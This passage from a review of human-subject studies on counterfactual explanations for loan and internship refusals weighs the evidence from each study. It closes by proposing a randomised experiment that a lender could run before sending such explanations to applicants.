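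As Kuhl and colleagues point out, players could also make any change they liked, and changing one plant never affected another. They could try again within a minute, while a loan applicant may get one more attempt after two years of saving. A suggestion that she can't carry out therefore does her far more harm than it would do a player. She also knows a lot about her own finances, whereas the players knew nothing about aliens.

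The result most likely to carry over from the game is that unnecessary changes make an explanation harder to learn from. A lender that starts from a real borrower's data therefore has another reason to leave out changes that approval did not require, but the game's results do not justify giving applicants advice they cannot follow.

### Choosing a course of action

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) used a task closer to a real refusal. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a course in a skill added one star. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent.

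Some students received a rejection letter with a counterfactual, which showed star ratings that would have been good enough. Others received one with reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order, much like the lists of main reasons that American lenders already send. Neither the model that rejected the students nor the explanations reflected the course timetable. A counsellor could follow the counterfactual in two semesters if the timetable was convenient, but needed three if it was not, even though another combination of courses would have worked in two.

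The first experiment had 100 participants after exclusions, and each of them saw both kinds of explanation:

| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that got the student accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, convenient timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, inconvenient timetable | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted, but the difference was too small to be significant. When the timetable was inconvenient, most participants still followed the counterfactual, and roughly nine in ten of their successful plans took the full three semesters, compared with about half of those made with reason codes. The averages exclude failed plans, so they do not measure how long those students would have waited.

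The researchers designed the inconvenient timetable to make the counterfactual a bad choice, so the experiment does not show how often counterfactuals are bad choices in real life. But lenders rarely know everything that matters to an applicant, such as the better health insurance she would get by changing jobs.

In a second experiment, telling participants how much each skill counted did not work significantly better than giving them reason codes. In a third, participants saw two counterfactuals at once. More of their students were accepted than with reason codes, but their plans still took longer when the timetable was inconvenient. Reason codes were the least popular explanation in all three experiments.

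### Which change people would rather make

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether people prefer the closest counterfactual. In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined 20 loan refusals and chose between two ways to get each loan. One option was closer by the usual distance, which adds up the changes after dividing each by the feature's range. The other was closer by a distance that gave more weight to features the researchers considered hard to change. Participants chose the option closer by the usual distance in 63.81% of cases.

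Picking at random between two options would match the usual distance half the time, so 63.81% is a weak match. The rival option also came from feature weights that many participants disagreed with. For example, one participant ranked credit score second among the five features, and another ranked it last. The pilot therefore compared the usual distance with one poor alternative, and did not measure how often people would choose the closest counterfactual from a full list.

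In the main study's first video interview, 41 participants chose between pairs of counterfactuals for 25 refusals. A statistical model used these choices to estimate separate weights for each person, based on how hard they found it to change each feature. In a second interview, participants chose between a counterfactual that was closer by their own weights and one that was closer by the usual distance. They chose the first 80.2% of the time. This is good evidence for personal weights, because the weights were estimated from earlier choices.

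In the second interview, the interviewer also tested participants' limits by making the preferred option more and more demanding until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant would not consider an income rise of more than 20%, because it would mean changing jobs. Participants chose round and exact numbers about equally often.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings into a model that first discards any option beyond a person's limits, then uses that person's weights to pick the closest remaining one. Its reported accuracy of 84.37% comes from 27 correct predictions out of 32. These were the only cases, out of 369, in which both options were within the person's limits. Even if we treat the 32 cases as independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also built the model from the same interviews used to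 test it, and they acknowledge that it may fit those interviews better than new ones. The 84.37% and the pilot's 63.81% come from different people and different choices, so the gap between them does not measure an improvement.

A lender would also need about an hour of each applicant's time to learn her weights this way. Asking her which changes she rules out would be much quicker, and Choudhury and colleagues suggest letting people state their own limits.

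### What makes an explanation satisfying

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed the ratings that 196 people gave to 30 counterfactuals. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated each counterfactual on overall satisfaction and on seven narrower qualities.

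Feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction best, where trust meant believing that the change would bring about the promised result. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for either, on a scale from 1 to 6, was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. All seven ratings together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five without feasibility and trust accounted for 58%.

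The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. Ratings for most of the qualities did rise and fall together, so the 0.36 does not show that making a counterfactual more feasible would raise satisfaction by that amount. People can also be wrong to believe that the change would work. A loan applicant can't run the lender's model, so they might give a high trust rating to an explanation that is confident but false.

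People do not always want the shortest explanation. Domnich and colleagues cite research by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, even when some of the added causes were false. An applicant may therefore find a counterfactual that changes only income incomplete, even if it is accurate.

People's preferences also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people explanations of what automated home devices had done, such as a lamp switching itself on. The participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

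### Automatic measures and human ratings

If a computer could predict these ratings, researchers would need fewer participants. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether it could in 2026 with 85 counterfactuals, 30 about whether a mushroom was edible, 30 about a person's obesity level and 25 about heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into one quality score and compared it with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features, the size of the change and the distance to real cases.

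Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one measure had a significant correlation with the quality score, at 0.31. This was the trust score, the ratio of distances to the classes. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. The results for each subject differed:

| Subject | Notable correlations with ratings |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms | −0.38 to −0.64, for measures including number of changes, size of change and distance to real cases |
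| Obesity | 0.37 to 0.52, for the trust score, the variety of changed features and the share of important features changed |
| Heart disease | None significant |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers used the raw numbers, a negative correlation means people liked larger changes, and both conclusions are backwards. Either way, the main result still holds: the measures match people's ratings poorly and inconsistently.

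The study was also too small to detect weaker correlations reliably. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per subject, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.5 or stronger. Pooling all 85 lowers that threshold to about 0.3, but it can hide relationships that run in opposite directions for different subjects. Participants often disagreed with one another, which also limits how well any measure could match their ratings. With 126 correlations across the three subjects, we would expect about six to look significant by chance.

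Combining the measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of prediction model. On average, every kind of model they report predicted new ratings worse than guessing the mean rating. The best combination accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but the best of 127 attempts will look good partly by luck.

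All 85 counterfactuals came from the Prototypes method, which favours small changes and typical results. A wider range of methods, including some that produce absurd results, might have given stronger correlations. A lender still needs automatic tests to check whether a counterfactual is valid, because recipients cannot judge this, but it should not use the same tests to predict whether people will find the explanation helpful.

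### People with something at stake

None of these experiments followed people whom a real lender or employer had turned down. The closest was a study by Černý and colleagues, who used 20 people's own card transactions to recommend shops that offered them cash back. Each explanation listed shops to leave out of the person's history, rather than ratings.

Participants rated how much sense the explanations from five versions of the search made, and every version averaged more than 4 out of 6. The version with the highest average did not use a model of plausibility. But another version without one scored significantly lower, so leaving out plausibility was probably not the reason for the top version's success. The top version also listed the fewest shops, about three on average, and participants said they preferred short lists. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether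 the explanations helped people understand the recommendations.

Professionals may ignore counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study by Yacoby and colleagues in which judges assessed the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The judges at first misinterpreted the counterfactuals, then disregarded them and relied on their own expertise. But the judges were making the decisions, and a defendant might have read the same explanations more carefully.

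### A check before release

A lender can run its own experiment before it sends counterfactuals to applicants. It should recruit people who resemble its applicants and give them realistic but fictional files. The task depends on what the explanation is for:

| Aim | Task | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predict the model's decisions on new files, without explanations | Correct predictions |
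| Contesting | Find a planted error in a refused applicant's file | Errors found, and correct entries disputed by mistake |
| Advice | Plan how to get the loan | Plans that the model would approve, and the time they would take |

None of the experiments above tested whether counterfactuals help people contest a decision, so lenders have the least evidence to support sending counterfactuals for this purpose.

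When the explanation is meant as advice, the task should include facts that the lender's model does not use. A participant might read that her employer has frozen pay for two years and that she can save £200 a month. If the explanation mentions only income, she may give up or plan to change jobs. If it also mentions savings, she can see that she would have the extra £3,500 in about 18 months.

The lender should assign participants at random to at least three groups. One gets the counterfactual, one gets only the decision, and one gets the list of main reasons the lender sends now or could easily send. Without the third group, the lender might credit the counterfactual with a benefit that any explanation would bring. Kuhl and colleagues also recommend a comparison with nonsensical explanations. If people rate those as highly as the real ones, their ratings are a poor measure of quality.

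After the task, participants can rate their satisfaction and say how sure they are of their answer. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) also separates these outcomes by asking participants to predict which of several cases the model will be more confident about and to rate trust and satisfaction on separate scales.

The groups have to be large enough to detect a difference. Suppose 60% of people who see only the decision make a successful plan. If each person makes one plan, the lender needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%, about 350 for a rise to 70%, and almost 1,500 for a rise to 65%. Giving each person several tasks would reduce these numbers.

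Before it sees any results, the lender should write down which ones would stop the release. Three would be good reasons to stop:

- People with the counterfactual do no better at the task than people who saw only the decision.
- They do worse than people with the list of reasons in any of the planned situations, or the results are too uncertain to rule out a serious loss.
- They are more confident than the other groups when their answers are wrong.

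High satisfaction should not override a failure on any of these tests. In Upadhyay and colleagues' study, 74% of participants preferred the single counterfactual, but it would have failed the second test because it delayed students with an inconvenient timetable by an average of 0.43 semesters.

If the check fails, the lender could send two counterfactuals or add the list of reasons, then repeat the experiment with new participants. After releasing the explanation, the lender should also record whether people who reapply made the suggested change, whether the lender kept its promise, and whether they repaid the loan.
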